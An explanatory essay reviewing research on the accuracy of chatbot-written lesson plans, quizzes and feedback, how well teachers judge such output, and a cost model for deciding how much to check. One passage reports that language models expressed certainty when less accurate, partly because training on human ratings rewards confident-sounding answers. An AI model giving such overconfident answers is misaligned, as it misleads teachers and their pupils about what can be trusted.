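An error rate of 2% isn't in itself a reason to avoid chatbots, because teachers' other sources have faults too. More than half of American history teachers use Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell materials to each other, according to a survey that Trust and colleagues cite. The studies they review found that much of the material on the site was of low to moderate quality and poorly aligned with curriculum standards. They also cite research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of Bloom's taxonomy, a fault that Trust and colleagues found in the chatbots' plans too. But they didn't apply their own coding to any human-written plans, so their results can't show whether those are better than the chatbots' plans. In Education Week (2025), Maloy said that pupils taught from the AI plans would be "just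 getting a conventional textbook represented in a different way". This criticism also suggests that the plans were about as good as the textbooks schools already use.

Isley and colleagues compared test questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini with questions that experts had written for a national exam. In spring 2025, about 1,200 students in 71 university classes took ten-question tests written by o3-mini, and about 480 students in 20 statistics classes took tests made of the expert questions. The AI questions were easier, with 60% of answers correct compared with 39%, but they were about as good as the expert questions at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

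If a question's answer key is wrong, the best students tend to lose the mark, so the question separates strong students from weak ones poorly. How well a question separates students is therefore indirect evidence about its key. None of the AI questions fell in the lowest band on this measure, while two of the 24 expert questions did. A few wrong keys could still have gone unnoticed. Only about 17 students answered a typical AI question, compared with about 200 for each expert question, and the statistical method pulls estimates based on little data towards the average. The method also rules out negative values, which a badly wrong key could otherwise produce. Unlike most teachers' quizzes, the tests had also been filtered by a second pass of the model, which discarded any question where it disagreed with the key.

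Northcutt and colleagues compared how much students learned from AI and human tutors. On average, students with an AI tutor improved by 6.2 percentage points more than students with no tutor, and students with a human tutor by 7.0 points more. The two gains were statistically equivalent by the researchers' test. Any errors in the AI tutors' keys did not stop students from learning, but nobody counted the human tutors' errors. The quality panels in English trials of AI-assisted planning are a closer comparison for ordinary school lessons.

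### What teachers actually ask for

In nearly all of these studies, researchers chose the prompts. Trust and colleagues took more care than most by first asking ten local history teachers what they would type. Most gave a broad request, such as one for a one-day lesson on a topic, and only two said they would ask the chatbot to revise its first answer. The researchers therefore judged first drafts from short prompts. It is unknown how much the results would differ for a teacher who uploads her scheme of work, asks for changes and uses a newer model.

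For a better estimate, specialists would need to check the chatbots' answers in a sample of teachers' real conversations, across subjects and age groups. The sample would have to include schools, because most of the figures for answer keys and feedback come from university courses or an admission test for graduates. Factual errors should be rarer in primary school material because it covers better-known facts, but it also has to be simplified, and simplifying an explanation can easily make it false.

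Published averages are also almost no guide to accuracy on local content, because large tests tend to use questions whose answers many people can verify, such as the hosts of the World Cup. The history teacher asked about her own station, the sort of rarely recorded fact that a model will get wrong most often if Kalai and colleagues are right.

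## When accuracy is measured, do people's judgements follow it?

People judge chatbot answers only a little better than chance when they see just the answer and its explanation. They do better when they know the subject, but a well-written wrong answer can still fool them. This evidence comes from experiments in which researchers knew whether each output was right and recorded how people judged it. The surveys of teachers and the tests of chatbots each cover only one of these.

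### Two tests of a person's confidence

Researchers usually ask people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how likely each answer is to be right. They can then run two checks, and a person can pass one but fail the other. The first is whether average confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The second is whether people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

Suppose the history teacher gets a key with eight right answers and two wrong ones, and a colleague rates the same key.

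| | Eight right answers | Two wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| History teacher | four at 90%, four at 70% | one at 90%, one at 70% | 80% |
| Colleague | all at 90% | both at 40% | 80% |

Both averages match the 80% of answers that are right, but the history teacher is just as confident in the wrong answers as in the right ones. If she looks up the five answers she is less sure of, she will find one of the two errors, as many as she could expect to find by checking five at random. Her colleague looks up two answers and finds both errors.

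The usual measure of this ability is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The key has 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs. The history teacher rates the right answer higher in four, lower in four and the same in eight, so

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{4 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 8}{16} = 0.5,$$

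which is no better than tossing a coin. Her colleague scores 1, the maximum.

Researchers also use a finer measure than the comparison of averages, called the expected calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The history teacher's error is 10 points, because 80% of the answers were right both among those she rated at 90% and among those she rated at 70%. Her colleague's error is 16 points, because everything she rated at 90% was right and everything she rated at 40% was wrong. By this measure the colleague is worse calibrated, although her ratings are far more useful for deciding what to look up.

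### Judging an answer by its explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and from a version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

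With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' average AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. Those probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, so they were a better guide to which answers were doubtful than the explanations were.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This was partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, and the models got only about half of them right. On an easier set, the same confidence might have been justified. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC as easily, since the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones quite well on the same questions.

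In a second experiment, the researchers varied GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind of response, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A teacher may likewise find an answer key more convincing because it comes with a page of notes.

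People gave much lower ratings to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am sure". The researchers had requested each wording regardless of how probable the answer was, then selected the cases where the wording matched the model's probability. In those cases, both calibration and AUC improved, but the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33% of questions, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted, so a warning is more useful to a teacher who can check the answer in a textbook.

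Chatbots often give no such warning, or give a misleading one. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research in which English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. Readers also take unhedged statements as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. The paper attributes the problem partly to training, because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

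Marking uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. In a large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking it on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for looking things up. People also judge answers by their consistency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites an experiment in which people responded strongly to whether a model's answers were consistent, and less to whether they were correct.

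### Guessing from one answer to the next

People can't test a chatbot on every kind of task before using it, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these generalisations in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

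For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers so focused on pairs more likely to change it and fitted a statistical model to the results. It predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Errors on easy questions seemed to matter most. People's expectations about chemistry changed when they saw a language model get a simple question about colour wrong, but hardly changed when it got the question right.

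This would be a sensible way to judge a person, since a colleague who can solve an economics problem can surely do basic arithmetic. But Meta's language model Llama-2 solved the economics problem and failed the arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can answer every question that another can and still do worse in use, because people may choose to use it for the wrong questions. Suppose the history teacher's old chatbot got 90% of national dates right and 30% of local ones, and she used it only for national dates. Its replacement gets 98% and 40% right. Impressed, she uses it equally for both, and the share of correct dates in her lessons falls from 90% to 69%.

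The researchers tested eight models for this effect. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the researchers assumed that people would use any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but worst when the assumed threshold was 99%. This is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, because the eight scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations were predictions from the fitted model.

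If teachers generalise in the same way, one obvious mistake may lower their trust in a chatbot more than a correct answer raises it. Participants in the automation experiments similarly distrusted reliable aids after seeing them make mistakes.

### What subject knowledge does

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) analysed ratings from 97 German university students, 16 of whom were training to be teachers. In February 2023, the students rated four answers to each of three physics questions, all labelled as ChatGPT's. For each question, ChatGPT had written three answers, which were all wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct.

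On the two easier questions, the students rated the correct answer as clearly more accurate than ChatGPT's. The gap was wider among students who thought they would have done well on the question in an exam, and wider still among physics staff who rated the answers in a pilot.

The hardest question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle after someone stirs it. Friction with the bottom of the glass creates a secondary flow that carries the scraps inwards. According to one of ChatGPT's incorrect answers, a current pushes the scraps up, then they sink and come to rest in the middle as the currents balance out. The students rated this answer's language as highly as the correct answer's, and its accuracy only slightly lower. Most had never encountered the topic, and those who expected to do well were no better than the others at telling correct answers from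 incorrect ones.

Ratings of language and accuracy correlated at 0.45 to 0.60 across the three questions. Good prose may have made answers seem more accurate, or students may have found explanations clearer because they believed them.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the teaching judgements of 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university and analysed the results of 218. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. One scenario described a pupil who seldom spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The experts' answer was that silence alone didn't show a lack of engagement.

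Two groups also received recommendations labelled as AI-generated. GPT-4 drafted them, and Yan revised them so that half agreed with a panel of seven experts and half contained a deliberate error. The misleading recommendation about the quiet pupil described her as disengaged and suggested calling on pupils at random. One group made its own choice before seeing the recommendation, and the other chose afterwards.

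| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Chose both the plan and the reason in a good recommendation | 65% | 66% |
| Chose both the plan and the reason in a misleading one | 26% | 47% |
| Right despite a misleading recommendation | 54% | 37% |
| Average confidence after a misleading recommendation | about 70% | about 69% |

The last row is calculated from the published accuracy and overconfidence figures. Trainees who saw misleading recommendations first were right much less often but almost exactly as confident. Within each group, trainees were more confident in their right choices (77% on average) than in their wrong ones (63 to 65%). These ratings concern the trainees' own final choices, so they don't directly measure trust in the chatbot.

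Both groups also failed to fully match about a third of the good recommendations. So the same trainees followed bad advice and passed up good advice, though some who matched a good recommendation would have made the same choice without it.

Trainees who knew more did much better. Before the main task, they answered six similar questions without AI, and in Yan's model each extra correct answer roughly doubled their odds of choosing correctly later. This is partly because better trainees get more questions right with or without advice, so the result doesn't isolate skill at spotting bad advice. Novices do seem vulnerable to it, though. In a randomised trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, correct ones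 did not significantly improve them, and the students' confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

Trainees who lack the knowledge to judge an answer may also refuse to accept it. In a study from Uruguay, *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), trainee physics teachers tried an electric-field problem and then read AI-written solutions, all of them correct. None accepted a solution as valid after a first reading. Those who had solved at least part of the problem could test the solution's physics and mathematics, while others withheld acceptance because they could not follow the working. Because there were no wrong solutions, this caution does not show that they could have told right from wrong. The exercise itself may also have made them more cautious. By contrast, in a trial cited in *Unreflected Acceptance*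 (2023), trainee physics teachers who were creating tasks with ChatGPT used them unmodified in 76% of cases.

Some flaws in chatbot material are harder to notice than others, even for people who have studied them. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024), 39 trainee physics teachers examined material that ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, wrote for a unit on sound. All 39 noticed that the learning goals used verbs such as "understand", which a teacher cannot measure directly. Only one noticed that the tasks lacked a real-world context, although the assignment had asked for one and the trainees' course had covered it. To notice this omission, trainees had to think of what the text should have included.

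### Lower marks for the machine

People can also undervalue good material because they think a machine wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found that raters could not tell unlabelled AI-written text from human-written text. With labels, they preferred the text marked as human by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

Teachers show the same bias. Mertens and colleagues randomly labelled AI-written feedback as coming from AI or a teacher, and teachers rated it less credible, useful and fair when the label named AI. Given the choice, 73% preferred the version with a teacher's label. *AI, Expert or Peer?* (Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment as background to its own study, in which 273 trainee teachers in Germany received feedback on a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson. The trainees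 had to guess whether an expert, a fellow student or ChatGPT had written each message. They recognised ChatGPT's messages 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected by chance.

Trainees who thought ChatGPT's feedback came from a fellow student rated it 1.2 points more useful, on a ten-point scale, than those who recognised it as ChatGPT's. This alone is weak evidence of bias, since someone who finds feedback unhelpful may conclude that a machine wrote it. That explanation cannot apply to the earlier experiment, which assigned the labels at random.

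The trainees then rewrote the learning goal. The number of suggestions they adopted depended on the quality of the feedback, as scored by trained raters. It had no detectable link with how they had rated the feedback themselves or whether they had recognised its source. A prejudice that changes ratings but not behaviour does little harm, but this result may not apply to teachers at home, who are free to ignore feedback they dislike. Jacobsen and colleagues had told the trainees to implement the suggestions instead of their own ideas.

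Evidence from other settings is divided on whether labelling text as AI-generated affects what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes one in which people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know the source. In another, knowing that AI had written the advice made people think its source less competent but did not change their intention to use the advice. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on a test of 1,601 Americans.

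Teachers may also be right to rate machine-written material low. Cooper, in *Music teachers' labeling accuracy and quality ratings of lesson plans*, asked 56 music teachers to rate eight plans without saying who had written them. The teachers could not reliably identify ChatGPT's plans but still rated them moderately lower on average (by 0.44 standard deviations). In a similar blind test, Kessner and Kaka's *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, ten specialists preferred AI-written plans to those of trainee teachers. How AI-written plans compare therefore depends on who wrote the human plans.

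### Does a favourable attitude go with better judgement?

Teachers who doubt AI can still defer to it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the five parts were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told half of them that a colleague had suggested the mark and the other half that an AI had.

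When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap from the fair mark by 22%. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. On average, the teachers were neutral on whether AI could mark fairly and slightly unwilling to let it mark.

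Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI because they thought it more able. This is doubtful because teachers in the study rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's. The effect appeared among humanities teachers and those confident with technology but was not detected among science and mathematics teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain. Confidence with technology is also a poor measure of skill. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) describes a mismatch between teachers' self-reported AI literacy and their scores on objective measures.

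The most direct test of whether people who trust AI more are better at telling good advice from bad comes from medicine. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gave more than 200 dermatologists both correct and incorrect AI advice. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to follow correct advice, but less likely to stick to their own judgement when the advice was wrong. Trust made the doctors more likely to accept advice in general. Both effects were small. The published test statistics imply that trust explained about 6% of the variation in following correct advice and 4% of the variation in resisting wrong advice (the article gives 24% and 21%, but these appear to be correlations).

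The trainee physics teachers in Germany fit this pattern. After they reviewed ChatGPT's work against set criteria, their average rating of its quality fell from 3.16 to 2.66 out of 5. Sadidi and Prestel report that some who had been impressed from the start listed the same faults as the others but gave them little weight and didn't change their opinion.

A teacher's attitude to chatbots, whether favourable or unfavourable, is therefore a poor guide to whether she can tell good output from bad. Her knowledge of the subject is a better guide. For teachers this is still partly an inference, because none of these experiments measured general attitudes in advance and then tested the same teachers on right and wrong chatbot material. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered experiment, comes closer because it is designed to give schoolteachers accurate and inaccurate suggested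 marks and record both their trust and which suggestions they accept.

### From other users to teachers

Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were judging answers on subjects they didn't know. Teachers should do better in their own subject, but a history teacher covering a geography lesson is in much the same position as those participants. The results on length and confident wording probably apply best to lessons like that, where the teacher has little else to judge by. The models in most of these experiments are also old. Newer ones make fewer errors, and the remaining errors could be harder or easier to spot.

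The experiments also contained far more errors than teachers are likely to meet. Half of Yan's recommendations were misleading, and about half of the multiple-choice answers in the American study were wrong. Suppose a teacher doubts 60% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.6. If half the answers are wrong, 60% of her doubts are justified. If only 2.4% are wrong, which is the share of mathematics answers that students disputed in the GRE tutoring sessions, then the share of justified doubts is

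$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.024}{0.6 \times 0.024 + 0.4 \times 0.976} \approx 0.036,$$

or about one in 28. Looking up answers at random would turn up an error about once in 42 tries, so her doubts would save her some work, but she would still find that nearly every answer she doubted was right.

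## How much checking does a lesson plan need, and how much do teachers do?

Teachers should check a chatbot's answer when the harm they can expect to prevent outweighs the time checking takes. The harm prevented depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, how likely the teacher is to notice a mistake, and how much a missed mistake would matter. Teachers who talk to researchers nearly always say that they check. In logs of AI-drafted messages to students, teachers and tutors send about three quarters of the drafts unchanged. This could mean that they check little or that they find little to correct.

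### Light checking can be the right amount

Neville Moray objected that a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. For example, an operator with several jobs will sometimes be looking at another dial when a fault appears, even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. To show that she was complacent, researchers need to work out the best way to divide attention among the jobs and show that she checked the machine less often than that requires.

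*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention and applies the results to data from earlier experiments. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the article rejects complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

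In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Checking a dial takes almost no time, so it can be worthwhile even if the machine seldom fails. Looking up a date takes longer, so whether it is worthwhile depends more on the error rate.

Competing work also makes complacency hard to identify. According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A busy person may leave the machine unchecked because she trusts it too much or because her time is better spent elsewhere. Similarly, a head of department who finds a wrong date in a colleague's quiz can't tell from the date alone whether the colleague checked too little.

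### A rule for deciding what to check

Whether to check an item depends on four quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the item is wrong.
- $d$ is the chance that checking finds the error if there is one.
- $L$ is the cost of a missed error, in minutes.
- $c$ is the cost of checking the item, also in minutes.

If the teacher doesn't check, she can expect to lose $pL$ minutes on average. If she does, she spends $c$ minutes and still misses some errors, for an expected cost of $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is cheaper when

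$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the history teacher asks for a 12-item quiz, that 5% of items are wrong, and that a half-minute check of each item finds 80% of errors. A missed error takes 20 minutes to fix, including explaining the mistake and correcting the marks. The chance that the quiz contains at least one error is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Checking saves time on average when the error rate $p$ exceeds $0.5/(0.8 \times 20)$, or about 3%, so she should check this quiz.

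Suppose also that the chatbot takes three minutes to produce the quiz, including her request, and that she could write an error-free one by hand in 30. The expected cost of each choice, in minutes, is:

| | A missed error costs 20 minutes | A missed error costs 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot and check every item | 3 + 6 + 2.4 = 11.4 | 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 |
| Use the chatbot and check nothing | 3 + 12 = 15 | 3 + 60 = 63 |
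| Write the quiz by hand | 30 | 30 |

Using the chatbot without checking takes half as much total time as writing the quiz by hand when missed errors waste little time, but more than twice as much when they waste a lot. Unchecked use becomes worse than writing by hand once a missed error wastes more than 45 minutes, while checked use remains better up to 175 minutes.

More exactly, misuse means skipping checks that would have been worth making, and disuse means writing the quiz by hand when using the chatbot with the right amount of checking would have been better. A teacher can also waste time on checks that aren't worth making. If she checks all 12 items, an error will still get through in about one quiz in nine, but she hasn't misused the chatbot.

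The example leaves out the time it takes to correct an error. If a correction takes $r$ minutes, $L$ in the rule should be $L - r$. The example also leaves out the mistakes teachers make when they write by hand, and the chance that a teacher who checks from memory will change a right answer to a wrong one.

The harm from a missed error is the hardest of the four to estimate, partly because much of it falls on pupils. A wrong date may embarrass the teacher for two minutes, but it could lose each of 30 pupils a mark in an exam. If she counts only her own two minutes, checking is worth her time only when more than 31% of items are wrong, and she would then check far less than her pupils need.

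### Checking some items and not others

The 5% error rate in the example is an average, and the teacher can save time if she knows which answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose that ten of the answers concern national events and are wrong 1% of the time, while two concern her town and are wrong 25% of the time. If she checks only those two, she can expect to lose 8 minutes on the quiz, compared with 11.4 if she checks everything. To save those 3.4 minutes, she has to judge the chatbot's accuracy on national and local events separately.

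The time per check matters too. Checking an item takes half a minute if the answer is in a textbook on her desk, but checking one about a local station could easily take two minutes. If all 12 items took two minutes each and a missed error lost her 20 minutes, checking would save time only above an error rate of 12.5%. If a missed error lost her 100 minutes, the total would be 39 minutes with every item checked and 63 with none checked, but only 30 if she wrote a quiz by hand about events she already knows.

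*The Checking Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies in regulated industries. An AI tool is worth using even if people review everything it produces, as long as checking takes much less effort than doing the work. It isn't worth using if checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision oneself, as in work that depends heavily on judgement. A lesson plan contains both kinds of work. A teacher can quickly compare a list of key dates with a textbook, but to judge whether a group activity will suit her class, she has to imagine running it, which is much of the work of planning it.

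### Better chatbots may not mean fewer errors in class

Now suppose a new model is wrong on only 2% of items. That is below the 3% threshold, so the history teacher should stop checking, and her expected time falls from 11.4 minutes to 7.8. But the expected number of errors that reach her pupils doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 per quiz.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of checking, reaches a related result for people who can vary how long they check. Suppose that each extra minute of checking catches the same share of the remaining errors, so that after $t$ minutes a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ of them is left. The larger $\lambda$ is, the easier the checking. If the original error rate is $p$, the total cost is $t + Lpe^{-\lambda t}$, which is lowest when

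$$p e^{-\lambda t} = \frac{1}{\lambda L}.$$

The left side is the rate of errors that get through, and the right side doesn't contain $p$. As the model improves, people who know its error rate check for less time and let the same number of errors through. Each halving of the model's error rate saves them the same number of minutes. Further improvements reduce the errors that get through only once the model is so accurate that people should stop checking altogether.

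In one variant, in which the person stops after finding a first mistake, more accurate models lead to slightly more undetected errors. An undetected error remains in 0.84% of the work when the model is wrong 2% of the time, compared with 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. These are predictions about ideal workers. The paper tests two of its other predictions, but on AI reviewers instead of people.

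Real teachers don't know $p$, and overestimating the chatbot can lose them more time than underestimating it. If the history teacher thinks the chatbot is worse than it is, she wastes at most the six minutes it takes to check a quiz. If she thinks it is better than it is and skips the checks, she loses an average of 42 minutes in the example where a missed error loses her 100. *Counting the Bandages* therefore advises people who are unsure about a model to err on the side of suspicion.

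A teacher who stops checking also stops learning how often the chatbot is wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should inspect the work of AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It suggests that as errors become rare, checks matter less for catching them and more for keeping the user's trust in line with the system's accuracy. But a teacher needs many checks to learn much about that accuracy. Even if 22% of items were wrong, one 12-item quiz in 20 would contain no errors. To be reasonably sure that the error rate is below the 3% threshold, she would need about eight error-free quizzes in a row, and by then the chatbot may be running on a different model.

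### What teachers in Punjab hand over

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 18 people between March and October 2026, including the computer science teacher who compared his test with the textbook. Thirteen were teachers in government, private, charity-run and vocational schools, four were administrators and one was a student. The researchers asked how much of each task the teachers gave to AI, or would give if they used it, and sorted the answers into four levels.

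| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | A draft that the teacher edits or reviews | Substantial or near-final help | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 13 teachers interviewed accepted drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none accepted AI-drafted learning objectives, the statements of what pupils should learn. One teacher let AI propose activities and put them in order, then decided for herself what pupils should learn and how the lesson would run. These results may slightly overstate the difference, because the interviewers asked about using AI to format objectives, not to write them.

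Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers hand work over to a chatbot when they can compare its output with an outside standard, such as a textbook or a marking scheme. The researchers call this standard-anchored delegation. It fits the checking rule, since a textbook makes checking quicker ($c$ falls) and more likely to find a mistake ($d$ rises). Objectives are different because they are the standard by which a teacher judges the rest of the plan.

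Teachers don't always accept a chatbot's help with marking, even when they have an answer key to check it against. Four of the five private-school teachers accepted drafts or substantial help with marking quizzes, compared with one of the six government-school teachers. The government teachers who refused had answer keys, but they thought pupils expected to see a teacher's own effort in the marking. We therefore can't infer much from their refusal about how accurate they think chatbots are.

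The failures teachers described were mainly mismatches with the curriculum. A college vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after one of its answers contradicted the prescribed textbook, though teachers kept using it informally. The physics teacher who warned about polished but incorrect content also said that ChatGPT could explain a topic in far more depth than his syllabus required.

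Fixing such mismatches can use up the time a chatbot saves. Only three or four of the 12 questions on the computer science teacher's test matched the textbook, so he had eight or nine to replace. With the times from the invented example, generating and checking the test would take nine minutes, and writing the replacements by hand, at two and a half minutes each, would take another 20 to 22.5. Writing the whole test by hand would take about as long, at 30 minutes. The teacher said that checking against the textbook was what made AI an asset, so presumably the process was quicker for him than this, or his other tests matched the textbook better.

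A teacher has to understand a textbook before it can help. A science teacher at several private schools twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support, and the lesson worked only after he went back to the textbook. He now reads the textbook first and uses AI once he understands the topic.

Teachers in government schools had the least time. A mathematics teacher with classes of 50 to 70 said that duties outside teaching, including polio campaigns and elections, had taken up a month of lessons. This teacher expected that teachers returning to such a backlog would not stop to consider whether using AI was harmful. Time for checking is hardest for these teachers to spare, so some of them might be right to check less. But if mistakes would do serious harm, then under the rule they should write the material by hand, for which they have even less time.

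Farooq and colleagues asked teachers what they did or would do, but did not observe them at work. One researcher rated how strong each theme was in each interview, and teacher review was rated strong in all 18, including the student's. If everyone says that a teacher must review AI output, the interviews can't show who checks it carefully and who only glances at the page.

### Other teachers' accounts

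Some of the limits teachers set have little to do with errors. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district in spring 2025. The district had promoted MagicSchool but had no formal policy on using AI in classrooms. Teachers welcomed help with routine tasks and relief from burnout, but worried about losing the intellectual side of their work and their relationships with pupils.

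*GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) describes a study in which trainee teachers wrote assessments with MagicSchool. The trainees found that it saved time, but stressed the need to check whether questions measured the right thing and suited pupils' culture. Their comments show that they knew they should check, but not how often they did.

Survey answers have the same weakness, including the high agreement among Nordic university teachers that they always assess the accuracy of AI content. It would be better to ask teachers about the most recent case, as Teacher Tapp did for AI use: which items in their last chatbot quiz they compared with a source, how long it took, and what they changed.

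### What teachers change

Logs don't rely on teachers' own reports, but they record edits, not whether a teacher checked the text. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) analyses 1,349 pieces of AI-drafted feedback that 117 teachers reviewed. The pieces averaged 43 words, and the teachers left 77.8% of them unchanged. For the same teacher, edited drafts were about six words longer on average than unedited ones.

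Teachers' editing habits varied widely. Fifty-seven of the teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed about two thirds of what they saw. Part of this spread must be chance, because most teachers reviewed only a handful of drafts and a few reviewed a great many (the mean was 11.5, with a standard deviation of 39.6). A teacher who left three drafts unchanged may have read all three carefully and found nothing wrong.

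In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, tutors had to approve, edit or rewrite every message from LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. They approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the messages they changed, 17.7% differed from the draft by ten characters or fewer, often because the tutor had deleted an emoji or made another small change of style. Larger changes affected about 21% of all drafts.

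The size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance. Correcting the year the history teacher's local station opened would change one character, the same as deleting an emoji, while rewriting a correct but dull introduction might change hundreds.

The share of drafts left unchanged is no better a guide to how well people check. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and teachers leave 78% unchanged. Their edits to the other 22% could have fixed every error, or could have changed only the style and left every error in place.

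These results may not apply to lesson plans either. A teacher can read 43 words in about 15 seconds and compare them with the pupil's work in front of her. A plan might be a thousand words long, and its dates, activities and answer key would each need a different kind of check. The tutors also had to make a decision about every message, whereas a teacher at home can print a plan without reading it.

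### Training can raise confidence faster than knowledge

Schools often respond to worries about AI with training. Lademann, Henze and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher training in the age of AI*, evaluated a four-week online course for German teachers in 2024 and 2025. The course covered prompt writing, data protection and ethics, with optional units on topics such as machine learning. Participants answered the same questions before and after the course.

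| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI, out of 30 (291 teachers) | 13.15 | 15.13 | 0.37 |
| "I use AI to help create my lessons and teaching materials", from 0 to 3 (436 teachers) | 1.27 | 2.35 | 1.32 |
| Feels well prepared to integrate AI into teaching, from 0 to 3 | 1.03 | 2.28 | 1.65 |
| AI in schools is more of a threat than an opportunity, from 0 to 3 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 0.42 |

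Teachers felt much better prepared, but at the end of the course they still answered only about half of the knowledge questions correctly. Their average score on the two questions about AI's strengths and weaknesses rose from 0.69 to 0.86 out of 2. The increase in reported use is partly due to the course's own requirements. *Teacher training in the age of AI* (2026), the published version of the study, reports that participants had to produce either an AI-enhanced lesson plan or an AI assistant of their own to earn their certificates.

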